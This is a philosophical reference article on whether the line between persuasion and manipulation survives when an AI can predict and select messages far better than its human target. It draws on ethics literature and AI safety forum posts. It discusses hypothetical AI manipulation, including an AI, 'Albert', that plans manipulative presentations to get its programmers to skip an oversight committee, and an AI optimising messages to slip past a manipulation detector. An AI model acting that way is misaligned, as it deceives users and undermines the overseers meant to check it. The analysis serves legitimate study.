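# Does the concept of manipulation presuppose that persuader and target are rough cognitive equals?

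## Persuasion, manipulation and a predictor far more capable than its target

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people commonly think objectionable, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. The influencer tries to change the target's belief, desire or choice. In the textbook examples, both are humans of broadly similar abilities. According to one argument, the line between persuasion and manipulation is a rule of thumb for roughly equal minds, and it cannot be clearly applied to an influencer that can predict how the target will respond to every possible message.

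### What people call manipulation

Robert Noggle introduces the subject with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026). Tonya plans to do Y, but Irving wants her to do X. He has given her his reasons without persuading her, and he is unwilling to use force. He could still make her feel guilty for preferring Y (a guilt trip), make her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his (gaslighting), let her know that he will sulk or end the friendship if she does Y (emotional blackmail), or nag her.

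Noggle lists ten tactics of this kind and thinks the word "manipulation" fits each reasonably well, though he expects some readers to object to one or another. Whether a tactic is manipulative can also depend on the details. For example, if Y is seriously immoral, making Tonya feel guilty about it may not be manipulative.

What Irving tried first was rational persuasion, that is, influence that works by giving the target reasons or evidence that she assesses for herself. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from Google DeepMind, add that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence stands up to the target's scrutiny. (They also use "persuasion" on its own for any attempt to change a belief or a behaviour, which makes manipulation one kind of persuasion. The contrast that matters is with rational persuasion.)

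Irving was unwilling to use coercion, which Cass Sunstein defines in *Manipulation* (2025) as the threat or use of force. Sunstein is willing to stretch the term to an employer who will fire anyone who refuses to work on Saturdays. Coercion is usually blunt and open, because the victim of a robber, for example, has to understand the threat for it to work.

The border between coercion and manipulation is not sharp. *Autonomy and couples' joint decision-making in healthcare*, a medical ethics article, describes a woman who chooses breast reconstruction because her partner threatens to leave her if she does not, and classes this as coercion. Noggle lists emotional blackmail as a manipulative tactic, and it is hard to see how the woman's case differs from that, except perhaps in how much she stands to lose.

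Writers on medical ethics often use "manipulation" for everything between rational persuasion and coercion. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* reports that the bioethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby has called this three-way scheme "in desperate need of conceptual refining". One problem is that the middle category is too broad. Dressing up for a job interview, for example, influences the interviewer without giving him much of a reason for anything, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation.

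Noggle sorts most attempts at a tighter definition into three rough families. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines the target's reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. The second defines it as trickery, in which the influencer gets the target to adopt a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or some other faulty state of mind, as Iago does to Othello. The third defines it as pressure that stops short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. Neither trickery nor pressure covers every case, since nagging tricks nobody and a lie need not put pressure on anyone. So some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, while others, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, deny that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures the concept.

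### Identifying manipulation and condemning it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes the identification question, whether an influence is manipulative, from the evaluation question, whether it is wrong. A variant of the story shows why they need separate answers. Suppose Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who plays on her emotions until she reveals where it is. Most people would say that he manipulated her and was right to do so. Many philosophers would add that the manipulation was still pro tanto wrong, meaning that there was a moral reason against it which other considerations may outweigh. On that view, Irving should have used an honest method if he had one that worked.

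Some people reject this separation because they hear "manipulative" as they hear "cruel", a word whose meaning already contains a condemnation. Sunstein rejects this view because he thinks a manipulative act can be good, and he defines manipulation before he judges it. The definition and the moral judgment still constrain each other. Anyone who defines manipulation as all influence besides rational persuasion and coercion, and holds that it is always wrong whatever the consequences, has to condemn the candidate in the smart suit.

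A doubt about whether the concept of manipulation works for very unequal minds is first a doubt about whether we can identify manipulation between them. We can't work out when an agent's manipulation is wrong if nobody can tell whether it is persuading people or manipulating them.

In debates about free will, "manipulation" has a different sense. It usually means that someone has reprogrammed all or most of a person's mental states, by brain surgery, indoctrination or supernatural intervention. Noggle calls this global manipulation. Philosophers use it to argue by analogy that if the victim of such reprogramming is not free, then perhaps nobody is free in a universe where earlier causes determine everything people do. Fleur Jongepier and Michael Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), call these cases "much crasser" than the ordinary kind. Irving tries to influence one decision,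 which Tonya still makes herself, and he leaves nearly all of her beliefs and character as they were. An influencer that predicts extraordinarily well but can only send messages is like Irving in this respect, because it can reach the target's mind only through what she reads or hears.

### Judging by method and judging by result

To judge whether Irving is persuading Tonya or manipulating her, a bystander will mostly look at whether he gives reasons, whether he is open about what he wants, and whether she can easily turn him down. Such features of how someone exerts influence, which people use to tell persuasion from manipulation, are method markers. They resemble the conditions that ethicists have set for nudges, which are small changes in how options appear that steer people's choices without force. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* reports that the debate over permissible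 nudging has moved towards requiring that the influence be easy to resist, transparent and rational.

No single feature distinguishes manipulation from persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many experts define manipulation as influence that works without the target's full awareness, and adds that the line between manipulation and rational persuasion is contentious in practice. But a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone can manipulate them without hiding anything. Accurate information doesn't guarantee honest persuasion either, since the influencer may have picked which facts to mention.

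Some evidence suggests that people without philosophical training use method markers. In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) asked Americans online to imagine that something had swayed one of their decisions, and to rate how manipulative they would find it on a scale from 1 to 100. 403 respondents imagined another person influencing whether they voted against a mayor, with or without giving reasons. Another 428 imagined a phone app influencing a decision about healthier eating. Both groups found the influence less manipulative when it came with reasons.

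The voting result is easier to interpret than the eating result. In the eating scenario, the app without reasons flashed subliminal images of healthy food, while the app with reasons sent text messages, so the comparison mixes the absence of reasons with concealment. The researchers also found that respondents rated the same attempt to sway their vote as less manipulative when it came from a close friend who shared their outlook than when it came from an acquaintance whose outlook they did not know. A follow-up study varied familiarity and shared outlook separately. A shared outlook clearly lowered the ratings, while the effect of familiarity was small enough that chance might explain it. So people do consider the method, but they judge influencers less harshly when they believe them to be on their side.

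The alternative is outcome-based evaluation, which ignores method and judges an influence only by its results, usually by how well the target fares. On this approach, Irving's influence on Tonya is judged by whether she is better off having done X, regardless of whether he argued or sulked. This differs from defining manipulation by its results. Jongepier and Klenk discuss definitions on which manipulation is influence that harms the target or reduces her autonomy, and they object that people can come to harm or lose autonomy in many ways without being manipulated. Outcome-based evaluation avoids this objection because it doesn't require saying which influences are manipulative.

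Some researchers consider both how an AI influences a person and what happens to her as a result. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four dimensions for describing manipulation by AI: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Only harm concerns the result for the person. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish "process harm" from "outcome harm". They say manipulation always causes process harm, because it works against the target's own deliberation, but causes outcome harm only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for her. They measured the two separately in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. For process, they counted how often a language model used manipulative cues in conversation. For outcome, they recorded how far participants' beliefs and behaviour shifted compared with people who had read information cards. The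 frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how successful the influence was.

That is a reason to doubt that either measure can stand in for the other, but the outcome measure is rough. It counts any change in a participant's mind equally, whether for better or worse. The honest parts of the conversation may have produced some of the change, which is why the researchers call the measure "persuasive" and not "manipulative" efficacy.

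### The three parts of cognitive parity

An influencer and a target have cognitive parity when they are roughly equal in knowledge, in understanding of each other's minds, and in ability to search for effective messages. An influencer can be far ahead in one of these respects but not in the others.

A persuader may know more of the facts than her target, as a surgeon knows how an operation tends to turn out and her patient does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with "a 90% survival rate" than one with "a 10% fatality rate", though the two phrases describe the same odds. A surgeon who wants her patient to agree could quote the survival rate. She would need to know something about how people in general react to numbers, but she might have just met this patient and have no idea what he is afraid of.

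A model of the other person's mind is a different advantage. The article on couples' medical decisions describes a partner who persuades a woman to have breast reconstruction because he knows how much her appearance means to her. He doesn't need to know more about surgery than she does. Jongepier and Klenk give the friendlier example of someone who recommends a route because it passes a flea market his friend would enjoy, and they point out that a gaslighter also relies on knowing his victim well, especially the victim's weak spots. Someone can have this kind of advantage even if they are behind in everything else. The teenager who wants a phone may know much less than her parents about money and contracts and still know exactly when they are about to give in.

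The capacity humans most lack is searching over many possible messages. A salesman can try a handful of pitches in a day. Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries out many versions of a website's content, layout and notifications and keeps whichever ones increase purchases, votes for a candidate or time on the site. The algorithm needs no facts about the product or theory of why people respond. It could still end up with a design that people would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen it on purpose.

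### Predicting a choice and causing it

A superhuman predictor is an influencer that can forecast how a person would respond to each of a great many possible messages, far better than any human can. It models minds and searches over messages far better than its target does, but in principle it might know no more than she does about the subject of the messages.

Companies have claimed something like this ability. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the personal data of about 87 million Facebook users, and in 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted the firm by telling an audience that it no longer had to guess which messages would appeal to whom. Jongepier and Klenk note that the effects of such profiling are hard to measure and that researchers have questioned their size. In later experiments that Akbulut and colleagues cite, language models were more persuasive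 than paid human persuaders, but moving the average participant further than a human does is easier than forecasting how one person will react to each of a million sentences.

Predicting a choice does not cause it. Someone who knows that his friend always orders the fish plays no part in her ordering it. But a predictor begins to influence its target when it uses its forecasts to choose what the target will read.

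Suppose there are 10,000 messages that Irving might send to Tonya. Three of them would give a 60% probability that she does X, and the rest would give 20%. If Irving picks ten at random, he has about a 0.3% chance of including one of the three. Even if he knows Tonya well enough to make each pick a hundred times more likely to be one of the three, his chance is only about one in four. A perfect predictor can find all three before sending anything. Sending one of them makes Tonya 40 percentage points more likely to do X than an ordinary message would.

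Those 40 points come from selecting the message, and they depend on Tonya as well as on the predictor. If she were equally likely to do X whatever she read, even perfect forecasts would give the predictor no influence over her. The figures also don't specify what the three messages say. They could be threats to sulk, or they could just as well be true and relevant facts about X that were new to her. If they were such facts, she would be weighing evidence, just as she would if Irving had found the same facts by luck.

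## The argument from rough cognitive parity, premise by premise

A predictor that can find the few messages that will sway its target may still choose to send her a true and relevant fact. Anyone who checked whether it was persuading or manipulating her would then see the usual signs of persuasion. According to the argument from rough cognitive parity, those signs mean little when the influencer is so far ahead of its target, and nothing can replace them. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

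1. People tell persuasion from manipulation by method markers, and the markers stand in for the target's control over her own mind.
2. Where the markers fail, nothing else in the concept of manipulation yields a verdict.
3. The markers do their work only if the influencer cannot foresee the target's response to each message and select the message accordingly.
4. A superhuman predictor can do both.
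5. Where people cannot judge the method of an influence, they can judge only its outcomes.

If the first four premises are true, the facts and the meanings of "persuasion" and "manipulation" don't settle whether a superhuman predictor is persuading or manipulating someone. The fifth premise adds that we can then evaluate its influence only by the outcomes.

The argument combines claims that several AI safety writers made separately, mostly on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. They mainly wanted to know how to build an AI that doesn't manipulate people. The meaning of "manipulation" was a side issue for them, so some of their claims support the premises only after adjustment.

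### Methods as stand-ins for control

The surveys by Niker, Reiner and Felsen support the first half of premise 1, since their respondents found an influence less manipulative when it came with reasons. The second half, that the markers stand in for something else, matters more to the argument. If openly giving someone reasons were itself persuasion, a predictor that openly gave reasons would be persuading, however it had picked them, and the argument would fail.

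An exchange on LessWrong bears on this second half. In *Hacking humans*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) listed three things people might mean by an AI "hacking" a human: getting him to do a specific action, changing his values, or overwhelming his independence completely. A commenter, Dagon, asked whether an AI would differ in this respect from a very charismatic person. Armstrong replied that people often grade methods of persuasion by their efficacy. They consider a quiet, rational twenty-minute chat fine, raving to a large mob dubious, and keeping someone awake for twenty days and nights while repeating the same thing to him brainwashing. He worried that an AI could change people as much as the dubious methods do while using only the "safe" ones.

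If he is right, people accept quiet chats partly because they have never been able to do much to anyone. People would have less reason to accept one from an influencer whose chats worked as well as weeks of sleep deprivation.

Dagon asked whether efficacy was the only ground for the distinction, and suspected that Armstrong was relying on an unstated principle about agency and free will. Armstrong conceded that it was not. As evidence that efficacy plays some role, he mentioned the stereotype of conservative parents who panic when their children go to university. He thinks these parents object less to what the lecturers teach or how they teach it than to the expected change in their children's values. But parents can dislike such a change without believing that the lecturers manipulated anyone.

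Efficacy is also the wrong test in some simple cases. The proof that there is no largest prime number convinces nearly everyone who follows it, and nobody thinks of it as brainwashing. Sleep deprivation would be objectionable even if most victims held out. Someone following a proof has control over her own mind, while someone who hasn't slept for twenty days does not. So the markers more plausibly stand in for the target's control over her own mind, as in premise 1, than for a weak effect.

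### Byrnes on manipulation and free will

This is a problem for premise 2. If the markers are proxies for control, we could try to examine the control directly when they fail, as a doctor who distrusts a thermometer can order a blood test. A defender of the argument has to explain why there is nothing to examine in such cases.

Steven Byrnes (2026) offers an explanation in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He starts by observing that people treat some of their own feelings as properties of things, so a dirty diaper seems gross in itself. They do the same with surprise, so animals and other people seem unpredictable in themselves, and not just to observers who know too little about them. Each person then seems to contain a self that wants things and causes actions, and nothing seems to cause its wants.

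On this account, people call someone manipulated when his action seems to trace back to another person's self instead of his own. In Byrnes's example, Bob deceives him about what a button does. When Byrnes presses it, people regard Bob's will as the real cause and Byrnes as Bob's instrument.

But no self is uncaused, since even a person's deepest desires have causes in her biology and circumstances. The intuition weakens when we notice those causes. For example, Byrnes says he might see himself as somewhat "puppeteered" by ghrelin, a hormone that his empty stomach releases. He infers that the better you can model someone, the less coherent it is to ask whether you are manipulating her. An influencer that modelled her very well would see her as one more system that responds predictably to interventions, like a pile of rocks that someone is balancing.

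None of the other writers comes as close to defending premise 2. If "control over her own mind" only means that her choices start from an uncaused self, nobody has such control, and the markers have nothing to stand in for. But a concept can still apply even if a theory people attach to it is false. People once believed that the sun rises because it travels around the earth, and the question of when it will rise tomorrow still has a right answer.

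Byrnes accepts that a faulty intuition can be harmless. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but that wouldn't stop him from working at NASA. He also takes an example from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Temperature is useful to observers who can't track every particle, yet physicists can define it rigorously. Byrnes looked for a comparable definition of manipulation and found none that solved his problem. One candidate defined agents as things whose goals are easier to predict than the steps they take towards them. It fails because a person whom an AI has brainwashed into wanting paperclips still counts as an agent if they pursue paperclips by clever means.

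One reply under Byrnes's post describes deception without mentioning free will. One party tells another falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give her false beliefs, and she acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Byrnes answered that a particular example need not mention free will, but that a lifetime of thinking in such terms affects the whole concept. Even if he is right, the description still works for the cases it covers, including lies told by a superhuman predictor as well as by Bob. It doesn't cover a true message that leaves the target with no false beliefs. Target-centred accounts, which define manipulation by what the influence does to the target's own reasoning, are meant to cover that case too, and they are the main challenge to premise 2.

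Byrnes was looking for what Wentworth calls a "True Name", a definition robust enough to keep working when a very capable AI optimises against it. Most everyday concepts have no such definition. In the discussion under his post, Byrnes says he is sure that socks exist although he couldn't define them mathematically, and that people should not be equally sure about manipulation. That is a reason to keep an open mind about premise 2, but it falls well short of showing that the premise is true.

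### How selection defeats the markers

Premises 3 and 4 concern foresight. The boldest claim about foresight comes from *What should a friendly AI do in this situation*, a LessWrong post by Douglas Reay that predates both Armstrong's and Byrnes's posts. The post describes Albert, an AI still under development that wants to be honest with its programmers. Albert learns that a rival AI will soon overtake it, and it wants the programmers to let it improve itself faster. It prepares a neutral presentation but predicts that they will respond by following procedure and waiting for an oversight committee. It then prepares another, using phrases that echo horror films the programmers have seen and arguments that exploit their poor grasp of exponential growth, and predicts that this one will work.

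A commenter called VAuroch argued that Albert would be manipulating the programmers either way. On this view, someone who can reliably predict how you will act on what he tells you cannot avoid manipulating you, because he knows beforehand how any information he gives you will influence you. VAuroch applied this even to the choice between slides and plain text, if the AI can tell that the programmers will respond differently.

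This can't be right as it stands. A woman who tells her husband it is raining, knowing he will then take an umbrella, hasn't manipulated him. VAuroch's conclusion also differs from that of the parity argument, because if everything a good predictor tells people is manipulation, then the concept does apply to predictors.

Premise 3 is more careful, because it requires the influencer to select the message as well as to foresee the response. To see why selection matters, suppose that 10,000 of the messages an influencer could send would get the target to agree by playing on her fear or vanity. A careful bystander checks for reasons, openness and ease of refusal, and catches 99 of every 100 such messages. An influencer who picks one of the 10,000 blindly has a 99% chance of being caught. An influencer who can also forecast the bystander's reaction will pick from the 100 messages that pass, and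 so will never be caught, even though the checks are as accurate as before across all 10,000. A reply under Byrnes's post describes the same danger, that an AI with a built-in manipulation detector could optimise against the person's behaviour and the detector at the same time.

Truthfulness is no better as a check. Armstrong has argued elsewhere that an expert who honestly wants to explain something will simplify, leave out details and emphasise whatever helps the listener understand. A clever manipulator does the same, and can even mislead with the whole truth by choosing the order in which he tells it. Armstrong concluded that no boundary separates manipulation from explanation. The only difference he could find was whether the listener ends up with a better understanding, which is very hard to measure. But that is still a difference, and it lies in the result rather than the method. If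 it is part of the concept of manipulation, premise 2 is false.

Because of selection, a bystander can no longer infer that influence is honest from a method that shows none of the markers. The markers are still evidence of manipulation when they are present. Albert's horror-film slides, for example, look manipulative however well it can predict its programmers. Armstrong (2018) draws a similar contrast in *The limits of corrigibility*. He thinks an AI could plausibly learn to avoid tricks, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information, but that this would be pointless if it could get the same result by subtler and more agreeable means. So the parity argument is strongest for messages that would pass as honest persuasion if a human sent them.

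Premise 4 is true by definition, since a superhuman predictor forecasts responses and chooses among messages. Such a predictor may never exist. In the discussion of *Hacking humans*, a commenter called Han doubted that an AI would understand people's social feelings better than they do themselves, and remarked that the AI systems of the time analysed human behaviour rather superficially. This doubt affects how much the argument matters in practice, but not what would follow if such an influencer existed.

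### The billionaire's valet and the turn to outcomes

Armstrong's 2018 post also contains the best case for premise 5. The post is about corrigibility, which means roughly that an AI helps its user and keeps him in control. Armstrong imagines an ageing billionaire who is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks his valet for the family photo albums, but he won't have time to look through all of them. The valet could skew the decision by putting flattering photos of one grandnephew on top, and that would clearly be manipulative. A representative selection would be better. Better still, the valet could ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on, and pick representative photos that bear on it.

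The case gets harder when the billionaire's own values are unclear. Suppose he claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also cares about flattery and could coax him into admitting it. Or suppose he wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could steer him towards valuing low administrative costs, help for animals or help for people in his own community, and any of these would fit the values he has now. Armstrong says the valet has "almost unlimited power" here.

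Armstrong then imagines an AI that can convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable one-hour conversation. No list of forbidden methods would constrain it, because it could always get its way without them. He concludes that corrigibility has to be defined by its outcome, by comparing what the person ends up doing, believing or valuing with some idealised version of what they should have done, believed or valued.

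But the outcome standard can be as indeterminate as the one it replaces. If the billionaire's values don't determine which charity he should support, they also don't determine whether the valet led him to the right one. So even if outcomes are the only thing left to judge, as Premise 5 states, people may not be able to judge them.

Paul Christiano, whose ideas about corrigibility Armstrong was examining, replied that besides looking at superficial features of behaviour or at long-term results, one can ask what the AI is trying to achieve. If it answered that it was trying to get him to believe something, he would tell it to stop, however pleasant the conversation was. An AI that wanted to continue would have to defy him or lie, and if it lied, it would need more lies to keep its answers consistent. Christiano hoped that further questions would reveal which kind of AI he was dealing with.

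Armstrong objected that it is trivial to mislead people with truthful answers. The valet could truthfully say that he was helping his employer write his will. Another commenter described an AI that sincerely tries to help but has a biased understanding of moral philosophy. It offers to explain the arguments for and against some value, presents them as clearly as it can, answers every question honestly, and leaves the user convinced of something false. Christiano agreed that an honest AI can still lead people into moral error. That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on such an AI, but it isn't obviously manipulation. A sincere teacher with mistaken views misleads her students without manipulating them. If the influencer's aim distinguishes misleading from manipulating, people have a criterion besides the markers and the outcome, even if a clever influencer can hide its aim.

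### Three advisers with the same message

Premise 3 combines foresight and search, and an example constructed for this reference separates them. Ana is deciding whether to take a job abroad. In each of three versions, she gets the same true message: "The team abroad does the kind of work you trained for, and the team here never will."

In one version, the message comes from a friend, who thinks it is the best reason for going. In another, it comes from a foreseeing predictor, which also sends what it thinks is the best reason but knows in advance that Ana will accept the job when she reads it. In the third, it comes from a searching predictor, which has forecast Ana's response to a million messages and picked this one because it makes her accept. In all three, Ana reads the same words, thinks the same thoughts about them, takes the job and fares equally well.

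The foreseeing predictor would have sent Ana the same message if it had expected her to refuse, so its knowledge has no effect on what it does. If the friend is not manipulating Ana, it is hard to see why the foreseeing predictor would be. VAuroch would disagree, but he would also have to condemn an old friend who knew for certain how Ana would take the news. *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* supports the more lenient view. According to the post, a superintelligence can simulate a person better than anyone else can, but this brings it no closer to deciding for her what she will do.

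The searching predictor chooses its message by what will work, so it would have praised Ana's courage if that had been more effective than giving her a fact about the two teams. But the markers are the same as in the friend's case. The message gives a reason, the predictor can openly admit that it wants her to accept, and nothing prevents her from refusing. When someone can easily refuse, there is usually a fair chance that she will, but here there is none because the predictor has discarded every message that she would have refused.

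*Optimisation in manipulating humans* proposes looking at optimisation power, which is roughly how hard an AI has to work to change a person into what it wants. By that measure, the searching predictor's million forecasts count against it. But the amount of searching can't be all that matters, because another predictor might search a million messages for the truth most relevant to Ana's decision and arrive at the same sentence.

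A reply under Byrnes's post suggests a test that takes account of the search's purpose by asking whether the outcome depends on who the target is. An AI whose goal is to make everyone favour pink ponies will adapt its arguments until even people who hate horses favour them, so the outcome is predictable without knowing anything about the person. Good counsel leads different people to different conclusions. If the searching predictor would have found a way to make Ana accept no matter what she was like, it fails the test, and the friend passes.

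The commenter acknowledges that the test isn't exact, because good advice should sometimes lead different people to the same answer. He also accepts that it classifies the adviser's decision-making and not the words, so the same sentence can be counsel from one adviser and manipulation from another. Ana's reasoning is identical in all three versions, so an account based only on her reasoning has to treat the three advisers alike.

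Byrnes discusses a related idea, that an AI should inform people without optimising for what they end up wanting. He thinks it fits ordinary intuitions well, but he rejects it for his purposes because he thinks an AI can't explain something new and unintuitive unless it cares whether the listener understands. Another commenter proposed that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence fully and leave the conclusion to them. The friend in Ana's story and the foreseeing predictor could satisfy that condition, but the searching predictor could not, because it chose the message for the conclusion Ana would reach.

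### No meaning, borderline cases or hidden verdicts

The conclusion that the distinction lacks determinate application has stronger and weaker versions. The strongest is that the concept of manipulation has no meaning when applied to a superhuman predictor, so asking whether the searching predictor manipulated Ana would be like asking whether a chess move was offside. Byrnes comes closest to this when he writes that the concept loses coherence as the modelling improves, though he presents the lack of a usable definition as his current guess. Albert's horror-film slides are a counterexample to the strongest version, because the word "manipulation" clearly applies to them. The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to messages with nothing visibly wrong with them.

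A weaker conclusion is that there are borderline cases, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Armstrong's denial of a boundary between manipulation and explanation amounts to this, since he adds that extreme manipulation differs from explanation and that banning certain practices might help. A commenter under Byrnes's post also insisted that some cases are clear, such as therapy or coaching, where people consent to having someone work on their desires. Another commenter questioned how central such cases are, since some people who consent to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated.

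Borderline cases also occur between equals. People disagree, for example, about whether nagging or a particular guilt trip is manipulative. The weaker conclusion is therefore relevant to parity only if a predictor would produce many more borderline cases than equals do. It might well do so, since it could search for borderline messages.

The remaining possibility is that there is a correct verdict which humans cannot discover. This fits the arithmetic of the bystander, since 100 manipulative messages can pass his checks only if they really are manipulative. It also fits Christiano's reply, in which the AI is either behaving well or constructing an elaborate web of lies, with "no blurry ground" between the two. But if the concept's meaning and the facts settle whether something is manipulation, then the concept applies determinately, and the problem is that people cannot find out the answer.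 Anyone who accepts that there are such undiscoverable verdicts therefore rejects the conclusion of the first four premises.

The strength of premise 5 depends on which of these is true. If the concept of manipulation has no meaning when applied to the searching predictor, we can judge the predictor's influence on Ana only by how the job turns out for her. If the problem is only that some cases are borderline, the method of influence still decides the clear ones. If there are correct verdicts but we can't discover them, outcomes are only a practical substitute. Ana could be very happy abroad, and the predictor could still have manipulated her without anyone being able to tell.

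## What it means for a concept to presuppose rough equals

Philosophers made claims of the same form as the parity argument long before anyone applied that argument to manipulation. They argued that justice, law or blame depends on facts about human beings that could have been different, and that it lapses or changes when those facts change. Although none of them was writing about superhuman predictors, their arguments show what a claim of this kind has to establish.

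### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

The closest precedent is David Hume's account of justice in the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). By justice he mostly means following rules about property, and he argues that people have these rules only because they are useful. To show this, he considers circumstances in which they would not be useful. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would have thought of property. If everyone cared as much about others as about himself, nobody would need promises. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever will save them, no matter who owned it before. Hume concludes that when the rules stop being useful, the obligation to follow them stops too.

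Hume then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us at all, and that they could own nothing except by our permission. Our dealings with them would not count as society, which "supposes a degree of equality".

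Hume's fallback resembles the claim that only the target's welfare remains to be judged. In both cases, a standard that protects the weaker party no longer applies, and only concern for that party's welfare remains. But an outcome standard could be stricter than Hume's, because people might enforce it against whoever runs a predictor, while Hume's creatures can rely only on the compassion of the strong.

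The two arguments also differ in what they imply about the original concept. Hume thinks it is clear that we would do the creatures no injustice by taking their food. If the parity argument is right, there may be no answer to whether the searching predictor manipulated Ana when it sent her the message that made her take the job abroad. So Hume's example shows how a moral obligation might lapse, but not how a question about it could lack an answer.

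His reason also doesn't transfer easily to manipulation. The rules of justice are useless in his example because the strong lose nothing by ignoring them. But the concept of manipulation is useful mainly to targets, who need to know whom to trust. Targets facing a predictor would need the concept more, even if they found it harder to apply.

Another of Hume's examples fits method markers better. He considers a rule that the most virtuous people should own the most. He thinks an infinitely intelligent ruler could follow it by deciding every case separately, but humans could not, because merit is hard to see and everyone overrates their own, so they need cruder general rules. Method markers may be such rules, for people who can't see directly what an influence is doing to someone's mind. A perfect predictor might not need them to judge its own messages, but its targets are as limited as ever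 and can't check its case-by-case judgments.

Hume also noticed that people are tempted to exaggerate inequality. He took for granted that Europeans were superior to the people he called "barbarous Indians", but he wrote that this supposed superiority had tempted Europeans to imagine themselves in the position his example describes, and to abandon justice and even humanity. Anyone who profits from a powerful influencer would have a similar motive to say that the word "manipulation" doesn't apply to what it does.

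### Reasons for a rule and conditions for a concept

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart makes a more cautious claim in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He assumes that people generally want to survive, and asks which facts about them give them reason to have certain rules. One is approximate equality. People differ in strength and even more in intellect, but nobody is powerful enough to dominate the others for long without help, since even the strongest have to sleep. So people need a system of mutual restraint. Another is that people can easily hurt each other. If they became as hard to injure as animals with thick shells, an obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear.

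These facts are reasons for having a rule, but they aren't part of what the words in the rule mean. If people had shells, "killing" would still mean what it means now, and someone who cracked his neighbour's shell and stabbed him would have killed him. Hart thinks some other concepts depend more deeply on such facts. He says the concepts of danger, safety, harm and benefit would not stay intact if we took away the general wish to live, because we use them to assess things by what they contribute to survival.

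Cognitive parity could matter to manipulation in one of two ways. It may only explain why people have a norm against manipulation and why they enforce it by looking at methods of persuasion. In that case, a predictor could still manipulate people, just as someone could still kill a man who had a protective shell. Or the concept of manipulation may make sense only if there is parity, just as the concept of safety makes sense only if people wish to live.

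The parity argument works only if parity is a condition of the concept of manipulation. Armstrong's remarks about quiet, rational chats don't establish that it is. If people accept such chats because nobody has ever been able to do much harm with them, they have a reason to change their rules when an influencer can, but it doesn't follow that they no longer know what manipulation is.

### Engaging with a person and managing her

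*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) draws a contrast that bears more directly on how a predictor would treat its target. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you won't resent the accident. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are reactions to other people's good or ill will, and we have them when we engage with people as participants in a relationship.

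Some excuses leave this attitude in place. If a man didn't realise he was hurting you, you have no reason to resent what he did, but he is still someone you could resent on another occasion. Other pleas, such as that he is only a child or that he is deluded, invite you to adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and to see him as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". If your attitude to someone is wholly objective, you can talk to him and even negotiate with him, but you can only pretend to reason with him.

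The searching predictor does something close to this with Ana, since it gives her a reason only because the reason will work. It is less clear whether a predictor so much more cognitively capable than her could do anything else.

Being able to foresee her choices would not prevent it. Strawson asked whether we should give up resentment and gratitude if determinism is true (roughly, if earlier causes fix everything people do). He argued that we adopt the objective attitude to a deluded person because his delusion leaves him unable to take part in ordinary relationships, not because we have discovered that his behaviour has causes. The same reply works against Byrnes's view that the better you can model someone, the less coherent it is to ask whether you are manipulating her. An accurate model of Ana would include the fact that she can weigh reasons.

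A large gap in ability doesn't turn Ana into a small child either. The incapacities Strawson mentions, such as living in a fantasy or having no moral sense, don't depend on how a person compares with the observer, and Ana can still weigh reasons when something much cleverer is talking to her. Strawson thinks that even parents can't adopt either attitude in a pure form, and that as a child grows up they gradually move from managing her towards treating her as someone who can answer for herself.

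The predictor's own nature is a better reason for doubt. According to Strawson, people can look at normal adults objectively for a while, to escape the strains of involvement, to help make policy, or out of curiosity. But he thinks they can't keep it up, because humans are naturally committed to ordinary relationships. A predictor might have no such commitment, so it could go on managing people indefinitely.

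It is also uncertain how far the two attitudes exclude each other. Strawson says that they are opposed but not altogether exclusive. Jonathan Bennett reports that he tried and failed to work out how far they are incompatible and why. One of Strawson's own examples mixes them. A psychoanalyst suspends his ordinary moral reactions to a patient to help the patient reach a point where nobody needs to suspend them. Similarly, a predictor could perhaps forecast Ana's responses to help her think.

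Suppose, however, that a predictor can only manage people. Then it never reasons with Ana, and everything it sends her is a way of handling her. That would be a judgment about its influence, close to VAuroch's view that a good predictor cannot avoid manipulating people. Strawson's contrast is therefore more useful for condemning predictors than for arguing that the distinction between persuasion and manipulation doesn't apply to them.

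Strawson also considers the proposal that we should take a purely objective attitude to all offenders, and replies that only the powerful could act on it. The advice to judge influence solely by its outcomes is similarly limited. It might help a regulator who can follow thousands of people for years, but Ana has to decide what to make of a message before she knows how the job will turn out.

### Giant cats, strange gold and three mothers

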